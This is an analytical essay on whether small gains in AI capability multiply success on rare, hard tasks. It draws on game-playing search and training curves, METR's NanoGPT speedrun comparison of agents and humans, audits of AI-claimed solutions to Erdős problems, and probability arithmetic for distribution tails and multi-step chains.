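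Training and search could also replace each other at a steady rate. A model with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This surprised Jones, who had expected search to take much less compute than training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them. So extra search may be the better use of compute for a single hard problem, at least until the curve flattens, but extra training is likely to take less compute for thousands of problems.

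### Why a weak model can't search its way to the top

Some use the flat part of the curve to make a stronger argument, that a small model cannot match a much larger one just by searching more. A search depends on the model's estimate of which moves are worth exploring. If the model fails to detect a serious early mistake, it will spend almost all its extra search on positions that a better model would have ruled out immediately. More search then makes it better at carrying out a mistaken plan. In chess, the opponent also chooses half the moves, and may not choose the ones the weak model predicts.

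Adding more weak searchers may not help. Kasparov, for example, beat a team drawn from the whole world. Ten thousand average players can examine far more positions than one champion, but they still need to recognise the best idea when one of them has it.

This explains why the Hex curves flatten, but it should apply less strongly to proofs. A chess program can rate a losing move highly, whereas Lean rejects an invalid proof no matter how highly the model scored it. Extra search on a proof stops helping mainly when the model almost never produces the necessary idea.

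Developers can also keep the benefit of a search by training the model on its result. A weak model with a search can choose the move that a somewhat stronger model would have chosen without one. Training on that move makes the model a little stronger, so its next search builds on a stronger model. AlphaZero works this way, and the method took the Hex models from random play to nearly perfect play. A flat search curve is therefore a limit on one model with one budget, and developers can get past it by alternating between search and training. The compute required still grows exponentially, since each 500-point gain takes a tenfold increase.

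### Equal steps on one scale are multiplying steps on another

Defenders of the steep view can accept all these measurements and reply that Elo is a logarithmic scale. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by 10. If each doubling of search adds 50 points, then eight doublings, or 256 times as much search, add 400 points and turn an even match into one with odds of 10 to 1. Elo then rises linearly with the number of doublings, but the odds rise exponentially.

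In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found this pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, where Elo rose with the logarithm of training compute, as it did in Hex. They pointed out that the same curve is a power law if we plot playing strength instead of Elo, on a scale where a player twice as strong as an opponent has 2-to-1 odds of winning.

A player's odds of winning grow faster than compute if each doubling of compute adds more than 120 Elo points, and more slowly if it adds less. At 120 points per doubling, or 400 per tenfold increase, the odds rise in proportion to compute. This is the case in a toy model that Jones describes, where a player's compute sets how many random numbers they can draw and whoever draws the best number wins. A player with twice as much compute as their opponent wins two-thirds of the time, so their odds are two to one.

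| What was increased | Elo gain per doubling | Change in odds per doubling | Extra compute for odds of 10 to 1, at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3's search, from 2,000 positions | 303 | 5.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Training compute in Hex | 150 | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| Random numbers in the toy model | 120 | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| Houdini 3's search, from 2 million positions | 79 | 1.6 times | 33 times |
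| Computing power of Go programs | 74 | 1.5 times | 42 times |
| Computing power of chess programs, 1957–2019 | 73 | 1.5 times | 45 times |

Training in Hex had increasing returns by this measure, and so did the smaller searches in chess, but returns for the chess engine Houdini began to diminish at around a million positions per move. The historical record of chess and Go programs shows diminishing returns throughout.

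The conversion to odds matters most for rare successes. A player 1,200 points weaker than the champion expects to score about one point in 1,000 games. A gain of 400 points raises that to about one point in 100 games. The same gain for a player who is already 400 points ahead raises the expected score only from 91% to 99%. At the historical rate in chess, however, the weaker player's tenfold improvement takes 45 times as much compute, so even here the expected score grows more slowly than the compute used.

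Success in a game, unlike in mathematics, also depends on the opponent. Elo measures relative strength, and any small advantage can decide a game. A conjecture doesn't become easier to prove because the next-best system is weak, so a program with a 10-to-1 advantage over another may still be unable to prove any conjectures that the other can't.

### Weather forecasts and the logarithm of intelligence

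Thompson and colleagues also found similar curves outside games, in three tasks with economic value. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a reduction of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts, and with a gain of 6.7 points on a 100-point measure of how well a program predicts a protein's shape. At the oil company BP, it was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of exploratory offshore wells that found oil, after adjusting for easy sites running out.

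The weather result is the most solid. US forecasters used nearly a trillion times as much computing power in 2017 as in 1956, and the three-day error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Better forecasts need so much more computation because doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much. The protein figure comes from only five programs. BP was the only one of four companies with usable data, and a success rate can't keep rising by 43 points at a time because it can't exceed 100 percent.

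Economists usually assume that output follows a power law, in which a 1% increase in an input raises output by a fixed percentage. When Thompson and colleagues fitted such curves to three tasks, a 1% increase in computing power improved results by between 0.02% and 0.11%. By comparison, a 1% increase in physical capital raises national output by about 0.25% to 0.4%. They conclude that computing has mattered so much mainly because it got cheaper so quickly, and that progress would slow if the price stopped falling. None of the three tasks is a search for a rare success, though. The results show that equal improvements often require multiplying compute by a constant factor, but they don't show how more compute changes the probability of solving a problem that is nearly out of reach.

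Some forecasters make the more general claim that intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute and data. They observe that an AI system's success rate on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold. On IQ tests, a person's chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If both increases reflect the same change in ability, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to roughly 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

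At that rate, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases. An IQ of 3,000, a figure sometimes mentioned in discussions of superintelligence, might require more computation than the solar system could supply. But the ordinary human range, from 3 SD below the mean to 3 SD above it, covers only 90 IQ points, or a little less than two tenfold increases. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as these forecasters estimate, crossing it would take less than two years.

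The exchange rate is a weak point in the argument. Redwood Research's preferred estimate of 1.2 SD for each tenfold increase corresponds to only 18 IQ points. AI models' scores on an unpublished IQ test have also risen by only 15 to 20 points a year. Proponents answer that models have uneven abilities, so their overall scores rise more slowly than their skill on any one kind of question. That may be true, but then the evidence for 50 points comes mostly from matching the widths of two sets of curves.

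Critics object that the way benchmarks are designed gives their curves this shape. Nobody publishes a benchmark that models have already mastered, designers mix easy and hard questions so that scores don't reach 100% too soon, and a score that can't exceed 100% must eventually flatten. The graphs might therefore look the same however quickly AI was improving. Proponents reply that the logarithmic description is the simplest, because the curves are symmetrical and about equally wide when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but lopsided and of very different widths when plotted against compute itself.

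The reply gives a good reason to put compute on a logarithmic scale but doesn't establish how much one more step on that scale helps. IQ scores can't settle that either, because test designers traditionally set the scale by ranking people and fitting the ranks to a normal curve, and there is little reliable data above about 145. Even the proponents think that a system 100 points ahead of its opponent would reliably win any contest complex enough for intelligence to matter. They also expect that the first system to reach a new level of difficulty would find many easy discoveries there. So intelligence could grow logarithmically with compute while results on hard tasks improved very fast.

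Equal improvements in prediction can bring shrinking gains on problems that are often solved and growing gains on problems that rarely are. If each added bit of predictive accuracy halves the errors, accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. When the chance of success is small, each bit may double it instead, from 6.25% to 12.5%, 25% and 50%. People who doubt that greater intelligence will come easily use the first series to argue that returns fall off near the top of the human range, but a problem that almost nobody can solve belongs at the start of the second series. The first series also doesn't account for long proofs, in which small gains in accuracy at each step compound.

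The sceptics also have an evolutionary argument. Humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, so evolution should have kept increasing it until the drawbacks of further increases outweighed the benefits. But those drawbacks included the extra food a larger brain needs and the danger of giving birth to a baby with a larger head. AI developers face neither problem, so the point where evolution stopped is weak evidence of where returns to intelligence diminish for them.

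### How long programs took to cross the human range

If returns were very steep near human ability, programs should have passed quickly from beginner to champion. AI Impacts (2020), a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, estimated how long this took in several tasks:

| Task | Range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years, 1957 to 2006 |
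| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years, from before 1987 to 2017 |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Recognising objects in ImageNet photographs | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Some of the dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting date from an unsourced graph in a book. It uses 2006 as the end date, nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because that was when the top program's rating passed the highest human rating. Grace could establish only that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020).

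ImageNet is the clearest exception. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and only three more to match a trained one. At the other extreme, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs took ten years to cross the narrow gap between near-expert and expert performance. Neither task involves much search, so chess and Go are more relevant.

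Go programs spent decades below professional level, then passed through the professional range in about two years. In 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap, when it defeated the European champion. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, the following year and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. By October a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one from May. AlphaGo's developers used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue had, so the speed of this progress partly reflects a sharp rise in spending.

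Calendar time is a poor measure of returns because it also depends on how fast compute grows. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, going from a beginner's 800 to Carlsen's 2882 takes about 400 million times as much compute, and going from a professional's 2200 to 2882 takes about 660 times as much. Chess programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, and at that rate the gain from 2200 to 2882 takes 20 years. If compute grew tenfold a year instead, the same gain would take less than three years. Returns would diminish just as much, but a developer might still be surprised by how soon the system passed the best humans.

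Chess may also be the wrong comparison. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson quotes Yudkowsky's complaint about "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the historical analogy that suits it. A related objection is that one can nearly always find some measure, group and period for which progress looks like a straight line. This is a fair warning about single examples, but it is less convincing against the Houdini and Hex experiments, where the researchers varied one input and measured the result.

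### What the same money buys from people and from AI agents

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides evidence from recent language models. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) notes that AI agents, which are language models that plan and run experiments on their own, set four recent records.

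In July 2026 METR used the contest to compare what humans and agents achieve for the same money. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human produce equal improvements. The agent is better value below that budget and the human is better value above it.

METR estimates that the early records cost about $200 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, because contestants were mostly copying existing techniques. Each later 1% cost about $2,500, or 16 hours at $150 an hour. Contestants spent most of that time on ideas that failed. The estimate relies on interviews with two leading contestants and on a language model's estimates of how long each change took, so it could be very inaccurate.

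The human results fit the diminishing-returns view less well than one might expect. After the cheap early gains ran out, each further 1% gain in speed cost about the same, even as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. At a constant cost per percentage gain, speed grows exponentially with spending. METR found this surprising and doubts that it would continue over a wider range.

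The agents' returns diminished. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. Human contestants would be expected to gain about 4% for that money. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 gained nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300 for Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

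Spending more money mostly produced more changes of the same kind. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 versions of the training program, largely by trying different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the two leading models' ideas were good enough to accept, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Counting only acceptable changes reduces the gains to roughly 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5. According to METR, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and it finds most of these cheaply at the start, so running it again doesn't double the gain.

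The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in some ways. Experiments on expensive hardware made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better setup would waste less, but doubts that it would raise the maximum gain much. Other agents had also already improved the starting record, presumably using up some of the easiest gains. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% gain costs people $10,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 rises from $3,300 to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120.

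A better model changed the results more than a bigger budget did. GPT-5 made no progress with thousands of dollars, whereas GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving as spending rose into the thousands, and each doubling added a roughly similar gain. METR expects that agents' returns will eventually diminish no faster than people's. The curves for agents and people would then never cross, so the expenditure horizon would no longer exist.

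## The view that the gains are smaller than they look

An AI system can produce far more impressive results one year than the year before without having become much better. Terence Tao raised this problem in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. He spoke mostly about what mathematicians should value if AI becomes good at research, and set aside how good it already is. But in the written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he warns that most of the evidence doesn't come from controlled experiments. People announce successes but not failures, and often leave out what the attempts cost, how much humans helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

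### Successes without the failures

Suppose a system solves 1.5% of the open problems it attempts. Its developer can expect to announce 15 solutions after trying it on 1,000 problems, and 60 more after then trying the same system on another 4,000 similar problems. Anyone who sees only the announcements will see four times as many solutions the second time, without knowing that the developer tried four times as many problems.

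That rate is in the middle of the 1 to 2% recorded for Erdős problems in January 2026. The figure comes from *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database published by the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. It includes both failed and successful attempts, most of them at the time by GPT-5.2 Pro. In a social media post that month, Tao (2026) noted that more than 600 of the problems were still open, so even this rate meant roughly 6 to 12 solutions, enough for a steady supply of news. But most of the successes were on easier problems, and he saw no sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

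The database is an imperfect measure too. "Solved" means only that a model produced a claimed solution, and reviewers haven't checked every one. Contributors also choose what to submit, so some reporting bias may remain.

An average rate can also mislead if some problems are much easier than others. Suppose that 60 of 600 problems are easy, and a system solves 15% of those and none of the rest. It solves nine problems, or 1.5% of the total, but its chance on a hard problem is zero. Once people have solved the easy problems, its success rate will fall even though the system is as good as before. To measure progress, we need both the number of attempts and a set of problems that stays about equally hard.

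In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 problems and disclosed that an unreleased model had tried about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that this success rate of about 9% is impressive but much lower than the 45% in an earlier announcement. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, which is about 6% of those the model tried.

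At January's rate, 600 problems would yield about nine solutions. Going from nine to 234 is a 26-fold increase. Trying more problems contributed a factor of 6.7 and a higher success rate contributed a factor of 3.9, so more of the growth came from the number of problems tried than from the success rate.

This calculation is rough because the problems and budgets differed. If OpenAI's problems were harder than the typical Erdős problem, the improvement was larger than fourfold. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only what it judged significant, so some of the other 3,600 problems may not have been failures. But only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

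### What a solution cost, and who helped

A successful attempt can cost much less than it takes to get a solution once failed attempts are included. In the Erdős test, GPT-6 Astra's two official solutions cost $218 and $247. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, about 40 times as much, though they consider that sum modest for an important open problem.

Company announcements often give too little information for this correction. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten new results, which its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes as a selection. The software developer Willison (2026) understood the company to have spent less than $2,000 on each, and noted that it hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The sentence from OpenAI that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra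 Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* could also mean $2,000 for all ten.

For the October release, OpenAI reported an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to $100 to $1,000. If OpenAI spent that much on each of the 4,000 problems, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per claimed full solution. The average may not apply to the most famous results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the exceptions to OpenAI's usual procedure included work on the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture.

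Human help has a similar effect, because the published proof looks the same whether or not a mathematician suggested the approach. Suppose a problem has 64 plausible approaches, only one of which can work, and a model would otherwise pick one at random. A person who tells the model which one to try supplies six bits of optimisation and raises its chance of success 64-fold. If the announcement leaves out the hint, the whole gain appears to come from the model.

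Testers can remove the effect of human guidance by letting the model work alone, as Epoch AI did in the Erdős test. Company results are harder to judge. OpenAI said that nearly all its October papers came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, but it published the prompts for only ten results. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recommends treating such claims as unverified until people can use the model and replicate its results.

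### Solutions that already existed

Contamination usually means that the answer to a test question was in the model's training data, so the model can reproduce it without working it out. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. At one end, the full solution is already in print. Towards the other end, the model combines known results in a new way, which can be legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a particular proof falls on this spectrum.

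Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved after October 2025, mostly by finding solutions that people had already published. This early progress is useful, but it is evidence of skill at searching the literature more than at proving theorems.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give an unusually complete account. In December 2025 they ran a Google DeepMind research system on all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open, and mathematicians checked the most promising answers:

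| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that passed the system's own checker | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that mathematicians judged correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions, including partial ones | 5 | 0.7% |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers were mathematically worthless because the problem statement was flawed or the system had misread it. Eight of the other 13 were to problems that already had solutions in the literature. One problem was nearly identical to an exercise used in 2012 to select China's olympiad team, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered another. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team searched further. The team's experts judged that none of the five deserved its own research paper.

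Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without credit. They spent more effort searching the literature and working out what the problems meant than checking proofs. The proof checker Lean can't do that work, because a valid proof passes its check even if it was copied.

One way to avoid contamination is to use problems with unpublished solutions. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved but never posted online. Tao reports that in its second round, seven of ten problems received a passing grade for at least one of four AI systems, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The systems are unlikely to have copied their solutions. But seven is their combined score, so any single system may have solved fewer, and the contributors had chosen problems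 with short proofs.

Open problems also work, as long as testers exclude any solved before the model's training data ends. Tao accepts that some of the progress is real. When an AI system solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026 with little human help, he called it evidence of a "genuine increase in capability", but noted that most of the problems AI had solved earlier turned out to have solutions already in the literature.

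### Whether an older model could have done it

A new model may be the first to solve a problem only because nobody had tried the older model on it, or had spent enough money when they tried. In that case, the developer's latest improvements don't explain the solution, and the announcement may come long after AI became capable of it. Several existing models could become famous for solutions in the same month simply because people had started trying them on such problems.

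The remedy is to run old and new models on the same problems with the same budget. The Erdős test does this, but its list favours newer models because it contains only conjectures that were still open in August 2026. An earlier model gets no credit for anything it had already solved. In Epoch AI's announcement of the test, Bloom roughly estimated that AI had by then solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre, more than the two Astra solved officially. The earlier models' scores of zero may therefore overstate how far behind they were.

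### Ten times a very small number

Even an accurately measured gain can sound larger than it is. If a system's success rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, it has improved tenfold, but it still fails 999 times in 1,000. The table compares this with two other improvements, assuming that attempts are independent and cost $300 each:

| Change in success rate | Relative gain | Absolute gain | Failures per 1,000 attempts, after | Expected cost of one success |
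|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10 times | 0.09 percentage points | 999 | $3 million to $300,000 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 times | 9 percentage points | 900 | $30,000 to $3,000 |
| 1 in 2 to 9 in 10 | 1.8 times | 40 percentage points | 100 | $600 to $333 |

Someone who gets only one try should care about the absolute gain, and would barely notice the improvement in the first row. The relative gain matters if you can pay for thousands of tries and recognise a success, because it cuts the bill by $2.7 million. So the claim "ten times better at the hardest problems" may be true and important to a laboratory without giving any reason to expect success on the next problem.

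Very low success rates are also difficult to measure. In 100 attempts, a system that succeeds 1 time in 10,000 has a 99% chance of solving nothing, and a system that succeeds 1 time in 1,000 has a 90% chance. A test of that size would usually miss a real tenfold improvement. A single success after a long run of failures might reflect a better system or just luck.

### Longer runs or better training

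Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and successful ways of reasoning become more common. Some people argue that much of the gain came from longer reasoning rather than better reasoning. When developers first turned ordinary language models into reasoning models, training improved the answers somewhat even at a fixed length. But it also let the models make good use of about 30 times as much text, and the extra length produced more of the improvement.

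OpenAI's charts for o1 on the AIME, a US mathematics contest, support this argument. Letting the model use about 100 times as much computing per question raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. Matching the effect of three times as much computing per question therefore takes about ten times as much reinforcement learning.

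Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra computing at first because so little of it was being done. If it uses 1% as much computing as the model's initial training on text, a tenfold increase raises the total computing used for training by only 9%. Once it uses as much as the initial training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

If this is right, some of the apparent improvement in the generator comes from a larger search budget. But the estimates rely on slopes read from charts with no numbers on the computing axis. They also come from contest scores in the middle of the range, so they don't measure how training affects performance on problems that a model almost never solves.

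The main reply is that developers can train the gains from longer runs back into the model, as AlphaZero does with its searches. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds on a long run and developers can tell when it has.

But reinforcement learning already works in much this way, so the tenfold figure is an estimate of what it costs to train the gains back into the model. That cost may still be worth paying for a popular model. Suppose $100 million of extra training lets a model do the same work with a third of the text. The developer saves two-thirds of its running costs, so the training pays for itself once those costs would otherwise have reached $150 million.

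Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same $300 budget in the Erdős test. Astra costs about twice as much per token, so its budget bought roughly half as many tokens. Longer runs therefore don't explain why Astra did better, although its higher price may mean that it does more computing for each token.

### What one famous solution is worth

Supporters of the steep view can reply that if a system proves a famous conjecture and Lean accepts the proof, mathematicians have a valuable new theorem, however many attempts failed first. Critics also can't easily dismiss a famous problem as one that nobody had tried. However, Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famously difficult problem can be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

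This is a good answer to claims that AI can't solve important open problems, or that a 1% success rate makes a system useless. It also shows why a large relative gain from a tiny base can matter. But failed attempts still cost money. At $300 an attempt, a one-in-a-million success rate means an expected cost of $300 million per solution, and few conjectures are worth that much.

The answer doesn't support the claim that a small improvement in the system made success much more likely. To test that claim, we would need to know how often the old and new systems each succeed on the same problems with the same budget. We also can't tell from one success whether the system will solve the next problem. And the argument depends on ignoring failures, which is reasonable for proofs that a computer can check but not for tasks where mistakes do damage or nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

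Tao also questions how much a solution is worth by itself. In the past, people who solved a hard problem usually also developed new techniques, trained students and helped others understand the subject. He argues that solutions may no longer bring these benefits if AI companies try to solve as many problems as possible. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that, at Caltech in October 2026, he called the blind pursuit of solutions harmful to the long-term health of mathematics. If he is right, the number of solved problems could grow much faster than mathematicians' understanding of them.

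## When a small shift multiplies rare successes: the arithmetic

The three views disagree partly about arithmetic, and we can settle that part by calculation. How much a slightly better system gains on tasks where success is rare depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, the number of steps in the task, and whether the system can catch its mistakes as it works.

### Moving the whole curve

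Suppose the quality of a system's attempts follows a normal distribution, and a better generator raises the average by half a standard deviation (SD) without changing the spread. The table gives the share of attempts above each of four thresholds, measured in SD above the old average.

| Threshold | Share above it before | Share above it after | Multiplied by | exp(td − d²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
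| 0 SD | 50% | 69% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 SD | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 SD | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 4,300 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 6 SD | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 53 million | 19 | 18 |

The formula in the last column explains the pattern. The height of a normal curve at a distance t above its mean is proportional to exp(−t²/2). If the mean rises by d, the height at the same point becomes proportional to exp(−(t − d)²/2), and dividing the new height by the old one gives exp(td − d²/2). Most values above a high threshold are only just above it, so the share above the threshold grows by roughly the same factor. The approximation is good far above the mean but fails near it.

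The same shift helps more on a harder task because t and d multiply each other in the exponent. At 4 SD, it helps as much as taking about seven times as many draws from the old generator, and at 6 SD, about 19 times as many.

This is the clearest support for the steep view, but half an SD is not a very small improvement. It raises the success rate on an ordinary task from 50% to 69%, which any benchmark would detect. A gain of a tenth of an SD raises that rate from 50% to 54%, which could easily go unnoticed, and it increases the share above 4 SD by only about 50% and the share above 6 SD by about 85%.

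The result also assumes that the spread stays the same. If training makes the attempts more alike, so that the SD falls by an eighth while the average rises by half an SD, the share above 4 SD doesn't change. The share above 2 SD still nearly doubles, but results above 6 SD become six times as rare. A model could therefore improve on ordinary problems and get worse on the hardest ones. Conversely, widening the spread by 10% without changing the average makes results above 4 SD more than four times as common.

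The tail must also be as thin as a normal curve's. If the share above a threshold falls by the same factor with each further unit of difficulty, a given shift multiplies successes equally at every threshold. If the tail follows a power law, the shift helps less as the task gets harder. Suppose the share of results above x is 1/x². Adding 0.5 to every result raises the share above 10 by 11% and the share above 100 by only 1%. Raising every result by 10% instead increases the share by the same 21% at every threshold. Few experiments include enough attempts to show which of these shapes describes results as rare as one in a million.

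### More draws from the same curve

A larger search budget adds draws from the same distribution but doesn't shift it. The expected best of 100 normal draws is about 2.5 SD above the mean, compared with about 3.9 SD for 10,000 draws and 4.9 SD for a million.

Whether the best result is much more valuable depends on how the score translates into output. If each standard deviation in score multiplies output by a constant factor, output is log-normal. The table uses a factor of three. The power-law column uses the 1/x² tail described above.

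| Increase in draws | Gain in best score, normal | Gain in best output, log-normal | Gain in best output, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 1.3 SD | 4.4 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 1.0 SD | 3.0 times | 10 times |
| 1 million to 100 million | 0.8 SD | 2.5 times | 10 times |

With the power-law tail used here, every hundredfold increase in draws raises the best output only tenfold, the square root of the increase in draws. Log-normal output falls in between, and the width of the distribution matters more than its type. If each SD raised output by only 10%, going from 100 draws to a million would raise the best output by about 25%.

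When tails are thin, a better generator therefore helps a lot and extra draws help very little, while the reverse is true for power-law tails. The sevenfold gain assumes a normal distribution, so someone who cites the power-law distribution of mathematicians' publications can't also assume that gain unless the two distributions describe different quantities.

These figures measure how good the best attempt is. If we only care whether any attempt succeeds, the pass@k formula applies, and the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts until success becomes likely. Returns diminish sooner across a set of problems of mixed difficulty, where coverage often grows as a power law.

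Extreme-value theory, which deals with the largest or smallest of many draws, also lets us compare a larger budget with a better generator. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a system that makes k numerical guesses, from which a perfect judge picks the one nearest the truth. The average squared error is proportional to 1/k², so doubling the guesses cuts it to a quarter. But the error is also proportional to exp(t²), where t is how many SD the typical guess is from the truth. A generator that is typically 4 SD off therefore needs about 3,000 times as many guesses as one centred on the truth to reach the same error. Improving it to 3.5 SD divides the number of guesses needed by 6.5, the same factor that exp(td − d²/2) gives for the shifted curve.

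In their model, the advantage of extra guesses over extra training data shrinks as the task gets harder. When they tested small language models on school mathematics with a nearly ideal judge, the error again fell as a power of the number of samples, though with a different exponent. Their theory covers tasks where a closer guess is a better one, which is rarely true of proofs.

### Chains of steps

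If every step of a task must succeed, and each of its L steps succeeds with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability sᴸ. In the earlier example of a 500-step proof, raising s from 0.99 to 0.995 increased the success rate twelvefold. Over 1,000 steps, the same change increases it roughly 150-fold, from about 1 success in 23,000 attempts to 1 in 150.

In most such cases, halving the error rate per step raises the success rate to its square root. One success in 10,000 becomes one in 100, a hundredfold gain, while one in four becomes one in two, which is only a doubling. The proportional gain is therefore largest for tasks that almost always fail.

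*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(s), or about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% looks like stagnation on a short test, but it doubles the length each time. Length grows only in inverse proportion to the error rate, so if each halving of errors takes ten times as much compute, each doubling of length does too. The longer tasks alone therefore don't refute the diminishing-returns view.

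The team tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number assigned to each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones.

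Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers reasoning models could add in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps, Claude one in 2,000, and Gemini one in 540. All three would then be more than 99.8% accurate per step, yet GPT-5 could do a task 18 times as long as Gemini could. However, adding numbers is far simpler than research, and the researchers describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

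### Steps and tasks that are not alike

The formula treats every step as equally risky, but *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk in a long text, and that their number grows more slowly than the text. The paper therefore predicts a much gentler decline than sᴸ. Proofs may be similar. If a proof of 1,000 steps has ten hard ones, each with a 50% chance of success, raising that chance to 60% makes the whole proof about six times as likely to succeed. If it has only one hard step, the same improvement makes success only 1.2 times as likely.

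In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) question whether each step has its own independent chance of failing. They attribute mistakes on long repetitive tasks to tiny inaccuracies that build up until they cross a threshold. Their two-parameter curve closely fitted the accuracy of three models on most of the tasks they tried.

Differences between tasks also reduce the multiplication. Suppose half of a set of 1,000-step tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half have 1.9%. The average is 1%, as before, but the system now completes 18% of the tasks, almost all of them easy ones. Halving both error rates raises this to 30%, a 1.6-fold gain instead of a 150-fold one.

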